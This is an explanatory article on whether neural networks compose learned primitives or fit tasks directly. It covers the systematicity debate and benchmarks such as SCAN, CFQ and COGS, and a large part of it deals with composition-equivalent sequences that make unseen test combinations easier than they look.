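# Compositional generalisation and memorisation in neural networks: how large training sets for single tasks can hide a failure to compose

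## Composing a solution and fitting a task directly

Compositional generalisation is the ability to solve new combinations of familiar operations after practising other combinations. For example, someone who can sort a list and can reverse a list can usually sort a list and then reverse it without being taught that pair. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have argued since the 1980s over whether artificial neural networks acquire this ability. The question is hard to settle because, given enough examples of a task, a network can reach the same high score either by learning reusable parts and a method for combining them, or by fitting that task directly and learning nothing that carries over to the next.

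A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Researchers train it by running it on examples with known answers (the training set) and adjusting the weights to reduce the errors. They hold back other examples (the test set) to check the network on new inputs. Usually they split one pool of data at random, so both sets come from the same process. This is called an in-distribution test. An out-of-distribution test uses inputs that differ systematically from the training data. Most recent work on composition concerns the transformer, the design used in today's language models. A transformer turns each word or symbol into a list of numbers (a vector), then updates each vector layer by layer with information from the most relevant other positions in the text.

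### What a trained network may have learned

The crudest possibility is example memorisation, in which the network stores its training examples and little else. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) describes brute-force memorisation as making no use of patterns that the examples share. The classic demonstration is in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), where researchers replaced every label in a set of images with a random one and trained ordinary image networks on the result, with the usual settings. The networks fitted the random labels perfectly. No rule connects image and label in such data, so the network can do no better than chance on new images. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) found that networks that had memorised the same random labels agreed on the training examples but differed substantially on unseen inputs.

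A network with a task-specific mapping has learned the regularity that links inputs to outputs in one task. It can therefore handle new inputs for that task, but no part of the mapping would work for another task. A compositional solution combines reusable primitives, which are basic operations such as "sort" or "replace each letter using this table", by feeding the output of one into the next.

Researchers usually detect memorisation by looking for a gap between training and test accuracy. The gap is large when a network has stored its training examples, because these don't help it with new inputs. But a network that has learned a task-specific mapping shows no gap, because the mapping also works well on new inputs to the same task.

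Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe a wider family of such cases in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were at the other two corners. The network learned the positions, so it did well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing once the shapes moved. A rule about position and a rule about shape score the same as long as the test pictures follow the training layout. Geirhos and colleagues call a rule a shortcut if it passes the in-distribution test but fails the out-of-distribution one.

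The comparison with task-specific mappings is close but not exact. A rule about corners is wrong about stars, whereas a task-specific mapping can be correct on every input for its own task, so its limits appear only when the task changes.

### Six functions in sequences of four

Suppose there are six functions, each of which replaces every letter of the alphabet with another letter, one to one. A task applies four of these functions in sequence to a string of letters, with repeats allowed, so there are 6⁴ = 1,296 tasks. If function 3 sends c to k, function 1 sends k to t, function 6 sends t to b, and function 3 sends b to x, then the task 3-1-6-3 sends c to x.

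One way to learn a task is to memorise which output letter each input letter produces, without learning the functions in between. Because the functions act on each letter separately, a table of 26 entries describes any one task completely, and separate tables for all the tasks need 1,296 × 26 = 33,696 entries. The compositional solution needs one table of 26 entries for each of the six functions, or 156 entries in total, plus the ability to use the output of one lookup as the input to the next. Lengthening the sequences from four functions to five multiplies the number of entries in the separate tables by six, while the compositional solution still needs 156.

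Now suppose the examples are six-letter strings, with no letter repeated inside a string, each paired with the right output. Each string fills at most six entries in its task's table. After 20 random strings for a task, any given letter has about a 1 in 200 chance of not having appeared. A learner that fits each task separately will therefore get about 97% of new strings entirely right, and after 50 strings it will make almost no errors. A learner that composes also scores close to 100%, so an in-distribution test can hardly distinguish the two.

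With only two strings for a task, the picture changes. The separate table for that task holds at most 12 of its 26 entries, and a fresh string falls wholly inside those 12 letters about once in 250 tries. With no strings for the task, the table is empty. A learner that composes still answers correctly, provided the other tasks have given it the six primitive tables. (That proviso is not trivial. A learner that sees only first and last letters has to work out the intermediate ones for itself.)

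The important quantity here is the number of training examples per task, which the overall size of the data can hide. A collection of 64,800 strings might supply 50 for each of the 1,296 tasks, or 100 for half of them and none for the other half. Only the second collection leaves tasks for which a learner has to compose a solution. ARC, a collection of grid puzzles, also has little data per task by design, with only a handful of worked examples for each puzzle.

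Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) ran nearly this experiment in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*. They drew six random one-to-one letter maps, built sequences of two to six of them, and trained small transformers on a random 80% of the sequences at each length. They held out the other 20%, which were new combinations of the same maps. At length six no map repeats within a sequence, so there are 720 possible orders, with roughly 138 strings for each. By the arithmetic above, that is far more than it takes to fit a separate table.

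Some of these networks were direct models, which learn to give only the final output. They got 90 to 100% right on fresh strings under sequences from the training set, but 0% on the held-out sequences at every length, even two functions. The scoring was strict, since one wrong letter made the whole answer wrong, but the gap is still very large. The models can't have got the high score by memorising examples, because about 99.9% of the strings in the data were distinct. If they had learned reusable primitives and a working way to chain them, they would have had some success on the held-out sequences. The remaining explanation is that they learned a task-specific mapping for each sequence. Pruthi and colleagues also trained step-by-step models, which write out every intermediate string before the final one. These stayed near-perfect on the held-out sequences, so the direct models' failure does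 not mean that letter substitution is too hard for a small transformer.

An earlier study with the same basic design supplies a formal definition. For Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, a model M generalises compositionally if, for any choice of functions F₁ to F_L from the set and any input x,

M(F₁, F₂, …, F_L, x) = F_L(… F₂(F₁(x)) …).

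The definition concerns only outputs, so a complete table of 33,696 entries would satisfy it. Correct answers on all 1,296 sequences are evidence of composition only if the training data omitted some of them.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument, and the reply

The suspicion that a long enough list of memorised answers can pass for a rule is older than modern neural networks. In the 1980s, a movement called connectionism proposed to model the mind with networks of simple units that learn by adjusting the strengths of the connections between them. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn attacked the proposal in their 1988 paper *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, which still sets the terms of the debate.

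Fodor and Pylyshyn start from the observation that nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John". They call this property systematicity, and they contrast it with learning a language from an enormous phrase book. Someone who had learned English that way might well know one of the two sentences and not the other, because any page of a phrase book can be learned without the rest. They argue that speakers who understand one sentence also understand the other because both sentences consist of the same parts under the same rules, the corresponding thoughts do too, and mental processes respond to this structure.

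Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a connectionist network offers no such explanation. Its connection strengths reflect which things have occurred together in its experience, so training might produce a unit for "John loves the girl" with or without one for "the girl loves John". In their view, the network's representations form a list, and a list can contain any collection of items. Fodor and Pylyshyn also dismissed "storing all the pairs that define a function" as an inappropriate trick, even for some finite tasks, and the 33,696-entry table is such a trick.

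They object that connectionists stipulate systematicity when they should supply a mechanism that ensures it. They accept that someone could build networks that contain the one unit only when they contain the other, and that a network could implement a conventional symbol-processing machine. Later writers often credit them with the stronger claim that networks cannot behave systematically. Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, instead read them as arguing that association alone does not guarantee systematic behaviour, though a particular network may show it.

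In *From Frege to ChatGPT*, Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024) present the argument as a dilemma for connectionism. If networks fail to be systematic, they are poor models of the mind. If they succeed, they do so by implementing a symbol system, and connectionism then explains how the classical theory is implemented but does not replace it.

Paul Smolensky, a computer scientist on the connectionist side, gave the best-known reply. He argued that Fodor and Pylyshyn had overlooked distributed representations, in which many units together stand for one thing and each unit takes part in representing many things. A pattern of activity spread over many units can have parts even though no single unit does. Smolensky, in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, showed how. His method assigns one vector to each part and another to each role that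 a part can play. Multiplying every number in the part's vector by every number in the role's vector gives a grid of numbers that stands for that part in that role, and adding up the grids gives the whole structure. For Fodor and Pylyshyn's sentence, leaving out the verb and writing ⊗ for the multiplication, the result is

John ⊗ lover + girl ⊗ beloved.

The reversed sentence is girl ⊗ lover + John ⊗ beloved, which uses the same four vectors. A simple operation recovers whatever fills a given role, as long as the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others.

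This answers the objection that a network's states cannot have parts, but it is a weaker response to the demand for a mechanism. Smolensky himself notes that the analyst, and not necessarily the network, builds complex representations from simpler ones in this way. Whether ordinary training would lead a network to such patterns is a separate question.

Other replies challenged the argument's logic, and Russin and colleagues describe two of them. Robert Hadley pointed out that a programmer can also write an unsystematic symbol system, so the classical architecture does not guarantee systematicity either. David Chalmers noticed that the argument rests on basic features of networks, which a network implementing a symbol machine also has. If the argument worked, it would show that such a symbol machine lacks systematicity too, which nobody in the dispute believed. Both objections seem sound,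 and they undermine the claim that the architecture determines whether a system is systematic. But neither gives a reason to expect a network trained on examples to be systematic.

Connectionists also built models to meet the challenge directly. By 1994 there were quite a few, but according to *On being systematically connectionist* (1994), it was generally unclear whether they succeeded. Both sides agreed that some network could be systematic, so arguing about networks in general could settle little more. Researchers have to test what a particular network learns from particular data.

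The philosopher Gareth Evans had already suggested such a test, in a case that Russin and colleagues retell. A language has ten names and ten predicates, and so 100 possible sentences. One speaker knows the 20 words and how to join them, while another has learned 100 separate facts, one for each sentence. The two behave identically on those 100 sentences. A tester can tell them apart by teaching each speaker a new name in a single sentence, then asking about sentences that put the new name with the other predicates. Only the speaker who knows the words will understand them. One could also, in principle, look for compositional structure inside the speaker, which is much easier when the speaker is a neural network. Machine-learning researchers took up the behavioural version first, most influentially in SCAN, a 2018 test built from simple movement commands.

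## Tests that hold out combinations of known parts

The standard way to measure compositional generalisation is to split one dataset into training and test sets in two ways. A random split gives an in-distribution test. A compositional split reserves certain combinations for the test set, but every part of those combinations still appears in training. Researchers train the same kind of network on each split and compare the test scores. Because the task and the kind of network are the same, a large gap points to the missing combinations rather than the difficulty of the task.

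### SCAN and the word "jump"

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands in simplified English, and presented it at a conference the following year. Each command has exactly one correct sequence of actions:

- "jump" → JUMP
- "jump left" → LTURN JUMP
- "turn left twice" → LTURN LTURN
- "jump opposite left and walk thrice" → LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK

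Recurrent networks read a sentence one word at a time and carry forward a running summary. The best one, trained on a random 80% of the commands, got 99.8% of the rest right. Another got about 93% right after training on only 4% of the commands, or roughly 840. These scores are weak evidence of composition because the test commands were not very new. Even with 2% of the commands in training, every test command without an "and" or "after" had also occurred in training, eight times on average, alone or as half of a longer command.

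For the compositional split, Lake and Baroni trained networks on "jump" by itself and on every command without "jump", such as "walk twice" and "run opposite left". They then tested commands that combined "jump" with other words. The best network scored 1.2%. With "turn left" in place of "jump", the best score was 90.3%.

The training outputs explain the difference. Commands such as "walk left" also produce the action LTURN, so the network had seen it combined with other actions in many training sequences. It had seen JUMP only as the output for the single word "jump". The network's internal vectors fit this account. The vector for "run" was close to those for "look" and "walk", with similarities of 0.73 and 0.65 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The closest vector to the one for "jump" had a similarity of only 0.15.

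The test is arguably unfair, since nothing in the training data shows that "jump" behaves like "walk". Lake and Baroni accepted this objection and added combined "jump" commands to the training set. Accuracy on the remaining commands rose to 38.3% with 8 added commands, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. A learner with the rule "do x twice means x x" would need few or none of these examples. The networks could handle a new word well only after many examples of that word.

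The 90.3% for "turn left" is also weaker evidence of a learned rule than it looks. One network with about that score carried out "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left".

*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) introduced splits that test new arrangements of words already seen in other combinations, such as "jump around right". Recurrent networks generalised to a considerable degree on these splits. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), by Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, reports that the researchers who introduced the splits still concluded that the networks do not learn compositionally.

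### CFQ: measuring how new the combinations are

*Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) used a calculation to decide what to leave out of training, which Lake and Baroni had chosen by hand. Its dataset, Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ), contains 239,357 English questions, mostly about films and the people who make them. The network has to translate each question into a database query.

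A computer program generates every question by applying rules from a set of 443, and records which rules it used and how they fit together. Keysers and colleagues call the individual rules atoms (the primitives described above) and connected groups of rules compounds. Suppose the training set contains "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" The test question "Who produced Inception?" then has familiar atoms in a new compound.

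To compare a training set with a test set, they first work out how often each atom or compound occurs in each, as a share of the total. Writing p for the shares in training and q for the shares in the test, they calculate

C_α(P‖Q) = Σₖ pₖ^α · qₖ^(1−α).

This number is 1 if the two sets of shares are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. The two divergences are

- atom divergence = 1 − C₀.₅, calculated over atoms
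- compound divergence = 1 − C₀.₁, calculated over compounds.

Because the exponent for compounds is small, the measure depends mainly on whether a compound occurs in training, and much less on how often. For example, suppose there are only two compounds, A and B, and B makes up 90% of the test set. If B makes up 10% of the training set, the compound divergence is only 0.15. If B never occurs in training, the divergence is 0.87. With an exponent of 0.5, the two values would be much closer, at 0.40 and 0.68.

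An algorithm then assigns questions to training or test to maximise compound divergence while keeping atom divergence at or below 0.02. On CFQ this gives compound divergences of about 0.7. Keysers and colleagues trained three kinds of network, including a transformer, on about 96,000 questions. The networks scored 97.4 to 98.5% on a random split and 14.9 to 18.9% on the maximum-divergence splits. With a tenth of the training data they still scored more than 95% on the random split, so the random-split score no longer measured composition well before the training set reached its full size.

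The most useful result is that accuracy fell steadily as compound divergence rose across splits with intermediate divergence. Differences in divergence accounted for 81 to 88% of the variation in accuracy between splits, while differences in length between training and test items accounted for only 11 to 22%. Such a steady decline is hard to attribute to a hidden quirk in a single split. According to *-CFQ* (2020), the same relationship holds for networks designed specifically for compositional generalisation.

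### COGS: new places for words, and new structures

High compound divergence can separate training from test without any principled linguistic difference between them, as Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, objected. Their own dataset uses combinations that linguists would recognise and that never occur in training. The network translates an English sentence into a logical formula. For "A cat smiled", the formula is

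cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁),

which means that x₁ is a cat and x₂ is a smiling event with x₁ as its agent. There are 24,155 training examples and 21 kinds of held-out combination, with 1,000 test sentences for each.

Eighteen of the 21 kinds are lexical, meaning that a familiar word appears in a familiar structure but in a position where it never occurred in training. For example, "hedgehog" is the subject of one training sentence and an object in the test. The other three kinds are structural, meaning that the sentence structure is new. In one, phrases like "on the plate" describe only objects in training, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate", but describe subjects in the test, as in "The cake on the table burned". The other two nest phrases or clauses more deeply than any training sentence does.

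Kim and Linzen's networks scored 96 to 99% on an in-distribution test and 16 to 35% on the held-out combinations. Accuracy on the structural kinds was at or near zero. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes the lexical kinds as filling fixed templates, which makes the structural kinds the harder test of composition. The overall COGS score can hide this failure, since a network that solved every lexical case and no structural case would get 86%. As with "jump", lexical accuracy improved significantly when Kim and Linzen raised the number of examples introducing each tested word from one to 100.

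Some of the failures come from the length of the output rather than an inability to compose. Deeply nested sentences need formulas of up to 480 symbols, while the longest in training had 153. In 90.3% of the errors on these sentences, the network stopped writing too early. The transformer got only 13% of the longer formulas right even on the in-distribution test, so its failure on deep nesting is weak evidence about its ability to handle nesting. The recurrent network's failure is more informative, because it got 68% of those longer formulas right but only 2% of the sentences with more deeply nested phrases.

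*ReCOGS* (2023) identifies three incidental details of the formulas' notation that strongly affect scores. A network could therefore interpret a sentence correctly and still be marked wrong for how it writes the answer.

### Five separate abilities

Hupkes and colleagues argue that no single task can show whether a network composes, because researchers mean several different things by "compose". They distinguish five abilities and test each on an artificial task in which the network carries out instructions on strings of symbols. For example, "repeat A B C" gives A B C A B C, and "append swap F G H , repeat I J" gives H G F I J I J.

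| Ability | Test | Recurrent | Convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Ordinary test) | Random split | 79% | 85% | 92% |
| Systematicity | Pairs of functions that never occur together in training | 53% | 56% | 72% |
| Productivity | Longer sequences than in training | 30% | 31% | 50% |
| Substitutivity | Same output after replacing a word with a synonym known only from very short inputs | 60% | 58% | 90% |
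| Localism | Same output when the network must work out the inner parts first | 46% | 59% | 54% |
| Overgeneralisation | Applying the general rule to training examples that break it | 68% | 79% | 88% |

The rows for substitutivity and localism measure whether two outputs agree, and the other rows measure accuracy, so the numbers are not comparable all the way down. (A convolutional network combines neighbouring symbols first and then combines the results.)

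The drop in systematicity surprised Hupkes and colleagues, because a high score on the ordinary test already requires combining functions and strings in new ways. They suggest that a network may learn a frequent pair such as "repeat copy" as a single unit, which works for pairs that occur often in training but fails for pairs that never occur. The low localism scores support this explanation, because a network that applied one function at a time should give the same answer when forced to work that way. The affected functions also had slightly fewer training examples, which could explain part of the drop.

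Researchers still use this division. *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (2025) applies four of the five tests to a family of neural and quantum models. It omits localism because those models work locally by construction.

### What raised the scores

A network that scores low on these benchmarks after one training run may be capable of a much higher score. In *Making Transformers Solve Compositional Tasks*, Ontañón, Ainslie and colleagues (2021) describe an earlier experiment with 50,000 training runs of recurrent networks on a task much like the letter maps above. Almost all the runs fitted the training data nearly perfectly, but only about 2% learned to compose well enough to score above 80% on the compositional test.

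Ordinary training choices greatly affected accuracy on held-out combinations. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, re-examined the transformer that had scored 35% on COGS. Kim and Linzen had used early stopping, the common practice of ending training once performance on a validation set stops improving. Their validation set came from the same distribution as the training data, so the network did almost perfectly on it early on, and training ended while accuracy on the held-out combinations was still rising. Training for longer raised the score to 65%, and a few more adjustments raised it to 81%. In-distribution accuracy stayed at about 100% throughout, so it did not reflect these improvements.

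A second improvement changed how a transformer represents word order. The original design labels each word with its absolute position, such as 23rd, while the alternative encodes how far apart two words are. With absolute positions, a network can learn to end its answers where training answers ended, and it then fails when the test requires longer ones. One split of SCAN has answers of up to 22 actions in training and longer ones in the test. Lake and Baroni's best score on it was 20.8%, which rose to 60.2% when they gave the network the correct answer length.

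Csordás and colleagues raised the limit from 22 to 26 actions, so that length was the main difficulty left. Relative position encoding raised the transformer's score from 30% to 72%, and to 100% in a version that reuses the same weights in every layer. That version scored only 20% with the original limit, where 80% of the test commands also contain combinations missing from training. Fixing the length problem thus made the compositional problem easier to see. *A Survey on Compositional Learning of AI Models* (2024) reports that transformers with no explicit position encoding did better on tasks such as SCAN than those with the usual encodings, so the choice of encoding remains open.

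Sharing weights across layers is more directly linked to composition. In a standard transformer each layer has its own weights, so a network that learns "reverse" in one layer has to learn it again to use it in another. With shared weights, an operation learned once is available at every layer. Shared weights, relative positions and longer training together raised the systematicity score on Hupkes and colleagues' task from 72% to 96%, and the productivity score from 50% to 85%. Longer training alone raised them to 87% and 65%.

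Other gaps barely narrowed. On CFQ's maximum-divergence splits, Csordás and colleagues raised average accuracy from 19% to 20%. None of the many transformer variants that Ontañón and colleagues tried scored above 2% on SCAN's "jump" split.

Ontañón and colleagues improved accuracy by changing the network's output format. For COGS, the network attached a few labels to each word, and a fixed program turned the labels into the formula. Accuracy was 78.4% overall and between 23% and 68% on the three kinds of structural generalisation. For CFQ, the network could write "directed and acted in M1 and M2" in compressed form, without spelling out all four combinations, and accuracy rose from about 30% to as much as 55%. But people designed the new formats, which do some of the combining that the benchmarks were meant to test.

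The same reservation applies to special architectures. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) proposed a network with one pathway to choose which word to look at next and another to translate that word into an action. The second pathway needs only the pairing of "jump" with JUMP, which is in the training data. Russin and colleagues report that the network scored 78.4% on the "jump" split, and that a similar design with some added noise scored 98.8%. So a neural network can solve the "jump" split, but Csordás and colleagues note that solutions inspired by SCAN have brought only limited gains on other datasets. Lake and Baroni had also suggested training a network on many small tasks with similar rules, so that it learns the rules they share.

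Researchers also disagree about how to tune networks for these tests. Keysers and colleagues recommend using only a random split, because tuning on held-out combinations leaks information about the test. Csordás and colleagues reply that a random split is no help in tuning once every network scores 100% on it, and they want a separate validation set of new combinations. Both are right, because they are asking different questions. Keysers and colleagues want to know how a network performs on combinations that nobody prepared it for, while Csordás and colleagues want to find out which designs can learn to compose at all.

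### Pretraining weakens the control

Nearly all the scores above come from small networks that started from random weights and saw only the benchmark's own training set. They are no guide to what current language models can do, because those models are first pretrained on huge amounts of general text. Ontañón and colleagues report that earlier work had found pretraining helps on CFQ, but they left pretraining out to isolate the effects of network design. Russin and colleagues suggest that pretraining may give networks a general ability to compose.

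A held-out combination is new to a network only if the researcher controls all of the network's training data. A pretrained model's training text includes sentences about people seeing and feeding hedgehogs, so COGS no longer holds out "hedgehog" as an object. The text may also include SCAN itself, which has been public since 2017. A high score could then come from composition or from having seen the combinations in training, and researchers cannot tell which from the score alone.

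A low score from a pretrained model is easier to interpret, but it also needs checking. In *Gaining More Insight into Neural Semantic Parsing with Challenging Benchmarks*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied the translation of real sentences into formal meanings, a task on which the best system scored about 95 out of 100. In the random split, "I like chocolate ice cream!" was in the training set and the same sentence with a full stop was in the test set. They built a harder test by swapping or expanding parts of training sentences, so that "Bill was killed by an intruder" became "Bill was killed by an Irishman", and another test made of much longer texts. All five of their systems used pretrained language models, and performance declined on the new tests, in some cases dramatically. Length may explain a little of the decline even on the recombined sentences, which average 6.5 words,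 compared with 5.2 in the standard test.

Even when researchers fully control the training data, a model can pass the test without composing, because a held-out combination can compute the same function as one seen in training. Reversing a list twice, for instance, is the same as copying it.

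## Why an unseen combination may not be a new problem

Benchmark designers usually count a test combination as unseen if its exact sequence of functions is missing from the training data. Pruthi and colleagues argue that designers should instead look at what the sequence computes. A network that has learned "copy" can reuse that mapping for "reverse, then reverse" without combining anything. In their view, such overlaps account for much of the reported success of direct models.

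### Different sequences, same function

Pruthi and colleagues call two sequences composition equivalent over a set of inputs if they give the same output for every input in the set. One of their examples uses three functions on strings:

- "filter" keeps only the vowels, in their original order
- "mode" returns the most frequent letter, or the alphabetically first one if there is a tie
- "sort" puts the letters in alphabetical order.

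Applying filter, mode and sort in that order turns "banana" into "aaa", then "a", then "a" again. Applying mode, sort and filter also gives "a". The two sequences agree whenever the most frequent letter is a vowel. On "tattle", the first sequence still gives "a", but the second gives nothing, because the most frequent letter is "t" and filter removes it.

Sequences that are equivalent to one another form an equivalence class. The overlap between a test set and a training set is then

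δ = (test sequences equivalent to at least one training sequence) / (all test sequences).

When δ is 0, every test sequence computes a function that the network has not trained on, and when δ is 1, none does, even if the sequences look new. Pruthi and colleagues propose calling a sequence unseen only if its overall input-output mapping differs from that of every training sequence. Splits like SCAN's are based on the wording of the command instead.

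### Padding with a function that does nothing

Pruthi and colleagues used two datasets. One is the set of six random letter maps described earlier. Different sequences of random maps almost never produce the same function, and they found no duplicates when they compared every pair of sequences on 1,000 strings.

They designed the other dataset to resemble ordinary programming. It keeps filter, mode and sort and adds three functions. "Shift" replaces each letter with the next one in the alphabet (and z with a), "concatenate" joins two strings, and "union" joins two strings but keeps only the first occurrence of each letter. The six functions overlap a great deal. For instance, sorting after mode changes nothing because mode leaves a single letter, and concatenate and union give the same result when no letter occurs twice.

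The networks were three-layer transformers, though twelve-layer versions behaved similarly. The direct models had scored 0% on letter maps. To test how equivalences would affect this result, Pruthi and colleagues padded every sequence to seven functions with the identity, a function that returns its input unchanged. They kept the same maps, kind of network and random 80/20 split, but the direct models' accuracy became nearly perfect.

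Six maps and one identity can be arranged in 5,040 orders, but these produce only 720 functions, because the identity can go in any of seven places without changing the result. In a random 80/20 split, the chance that none of the six other orders equivalent to a test order appears in training is about 1 in 16,000. So the network has already learned the right mapping for almost every test item, and only has to match the new label to it.

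The networks were not very good even at this matching. They had to train on at least four or five of the seven orders in a class before they got the others right. A network that had learned that the identity changes nothing would need to train on only one.

Step-by-step models were near-perfect on both datasets, with or without padding. But on the string functions, they sometimes wrote wrong intermediate strings followed by the right final answer, so the final score overstates how often they carried out the steps. This never happened on the letter maps without padding, where a wrong intermediate string cannot easily lead to the right answer.

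### How much agreement counts as equivalence

Direct models also got many held-out sequences of string functions right without padding, especially sequences of four to six functions. To find out how much of this success came from equivalences, Pruthi and colleagues compared the outputs of every pair of six-function sequences on 1,000 inputs. They linked two sequences if their outputs matched on more than 1% of inputs, and treated all sequences connected by a chain of links as one class, which gave 14 classes. They put half the sequences in the training set and half in the test set, at first with no class in both, and then swapped sequences between the sets to increase the overlap.

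Accuracy on the test sequences was 0.4% when none had an equivalent in training, 10% when half did, 45% when 70% did, and 78% when all did. Gemma 3 1B, a small pretrained language model from Google, showed the same effect after fine-tuning (further training on the task). Having an equivalent in training does not guarantee success, since some sequences match only on some inputs and some classes are too small to provide enough training sequences.

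The 1% threshold is very strict, and the choice of threshold changes the result enormously. In a separate comparison, Pruthi and colleagues varied how often two sequences had to match to count as equivalent:

| Matching inputs required | Accuracy with no overlap | Accuracy with full overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 70% |
| 25% | 8% | 73% |
| 50% | 28% | 84% |
| 75% | 68% | 88% |
| 95% | 84% | 91% |

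Sorting and shifting illustrate why the middle column rises. Suppose the inputs are six-letter strings with no repeated letters. Sorting and then shifting gives the same result as shifting and then sorting unless the string contains a z, so the two orders match on about 77% of inputs. With a threshold of 95%, they count as different functions, so one can be in the training set and the other in the test set. A network that has learned only the first order and applies it in place of the second still gets about 77% of those test inputs right.

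A designer who chose the 95% threshold would therefore report that direct models solve new functions with 84% accuracy, while one who chose the 1% threshold would report 4%.

### Equivalent programs in a coding benchmark

Pruthi and colleagues looked for the same effect in LiveCodeBench, a benchmark built from problems on programming websites. It includes several solutions to each problem, and one of its tasks is to predict a program's output for a given input. Correct solutions to the same problem compute the same function, so they are composition equivalent.

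Researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, on 100,000 examples and tested it on nine problems with six programs each. In separate runs, they added four of the six programs to the training pool for none, five or all of the nine problems. Accuracy rose substantially when the pool included equivalent programs, and only slightly when it did not. Replacing the function names with random strings did not change this pattern, so the model was not just matching names to answers. The pattern varied between problems. On distanceTraveled, the model did reasonably well only when equivalent programs were in the pool, while on minLength it improved without them.

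This is much weaker evidence than the results on letter maps. Pruthi and colleagues acknowledge that they could not control the length, order or structure of real programs, and that some solutions to the same problem use quite different libraries. They do not claim that equivalence is the only cause of the improvement. Solutions to the same problem also take the same kind of input and often look alike as text, and these similarities alone could help a model. A small gain after fine-tuning on other problems does not show that a model cannot work through a program step by step.

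### Where each function appears in training

Equivalence can make a test too easy. Pruthi and colleagues also measured module coverage, which can make a test harder ("module" is their word for a primitive). A function may be common in training but rarely appear there in the positions, or next to the neighbours, that it has in the test.

To compare the two sets, they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of proportions is from another. For one position in the sequence, let pᵢ be the share of training sequences that have function i there, and qᵢ the share of test sequences that do. The divergence is

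D = Σᵢ qᵢ · log(qᵢ / pᵢ).

The divergence D is 0 if the test and training shares are identical. If "sort" comes first in 50% of test sequences but only 5% of training sequences, it adds 0.5 × log 10, or about 1.15, to D. In the reverse case, it would subtract only about 0.12. D therefore depends mainly on functions that are common in a given position in the test sequences but rare there in training. If a function appears in that position in the test sequences but never in training, D is infinite. The position-wise shift is the average of D over all positions, and the pair-wise shift is the same calculation for pairs of neighbouring functions.

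One condition from theoretical work is that each function must occur at least once in each position. These metrics turn that condition into a matter of degree. Pruthi and colleagues created a range of shifts between training and test by favouring different functions in each. At the most extreme setting, the sampling weights at each position favoured half of the functions by 220 to 1 in training and the other half by the same ratio in the test.

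Accuracy fell steadily for both direct and step-by-step models as the position-wise shift grew. It fell faster on the string functions, where equivalences give the networks more shortcuts to learn. Pair-wise shifts mattered less for the letter maps, where accuracy dropped only when the test used pairs missing from training.

Biased sampling also repeats some sequences and leaves others out. At the most extreme setting, a set of 360 sequences contained only 50 different ones. Pruthi and colleagues therefore trained other networks on unbiased samples with equally few different sequences. For the letter maps, almost all of the decline came from the shift in positions. For the string functions, the loss of variety explained part of the decline, but the shift still had a significant effect.

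Coverage also helps explain why step-by-step models did worse on sequences of a new length. Suppose a network is trained on sequences with six maps and one identity, then tested on sequences with two maps and five identities. Most positions now hold the identity, which they rarely did in training. Ramesh and colleagues had already tested an extreme case, training step-by-step models on sequences in which each map had a fixed place. The models handled new sequences that kept the maps in those places but failed when maps were moved, unless training had included some sequences with moved maps.

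### Two results that equivalence does not explain

Pruthi and colleagues use composition equivalence to reinterpret Ramesh and colleagues' results for direct models. The reinterpretation is only partly successful.

Ramesh and colleagues used strings of six symbols from an alphabet of ten. In their main experiment, a sequence had five positions, and each position had its own four letter maps plus the identity, giving 5⁵ = 3,125 possible sequences. Direct models failed to generalise even when trained on 2,000 of them, whereas about 100 were enough for step-by-step models. Still, the direct models' reported accuracy was well above the 0% that Pruthi and colleagues found on letter maps.

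Pruthi and colleagues give two likely reasons. Ramesh and colleagues averaged accuracy over all 3,125 sequences, including those in the training set, and they scored each symbol separately. A network that was perfect on the 2,000 training sequences and at chance on the rest would therefore average about 68%.

The second reason, that padding with the identity created equivalences, does not fit this experiment. Each position had its own maps, so moving the identity to another position changed which maps the sequence could include. Apart from rare coincidences, all 3,125 sequences therefore computed different functions. Padding did create equivalences in another of Ramesh and colleagues' experiments, but that one used step-by-step models. All five of its positions offered the same four maps, and the 3,125 sequences computed only 1,365 different functions.

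A further result counts against the broader claim that direct models fail on sequences that compute new functions. Ramesh and colleagues combined 25 letter maps with 25 shuffles, which rearrange the six symbols without changing them, to get 625 combinations that all compute different functions. Direct models trained on 250 of them generalised to all 625. When Ramesh and colleagues combined two letter maps instead, again with 625 combinations, direct models trained on 500 failed on the other 125.

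The likely explanation is that a shuffle and a letter map do not depend on each other. Replacing the symbols and then moving them gives the same result as moving them first, so a network can compute both changes in parallel. With two letter maps, the second lookup depends on the result of the first. Ramesh and colleagues suggest something similar, noting that one kind of function acts on a symbol's position and the other on its value. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim, that these direct models fail on new functions when one step depends on the output of another.

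Ramesh and colleagues also explain that this case is harder because a direct model has to compute every step in a single pass through its layers, so it may need copies of each function in several layers to apply the functions in any order. They prove that a transformer with suitable weights can compose maps directly in this way, but ordinary training does not produce those weights.

### Does a strict split remove too much?

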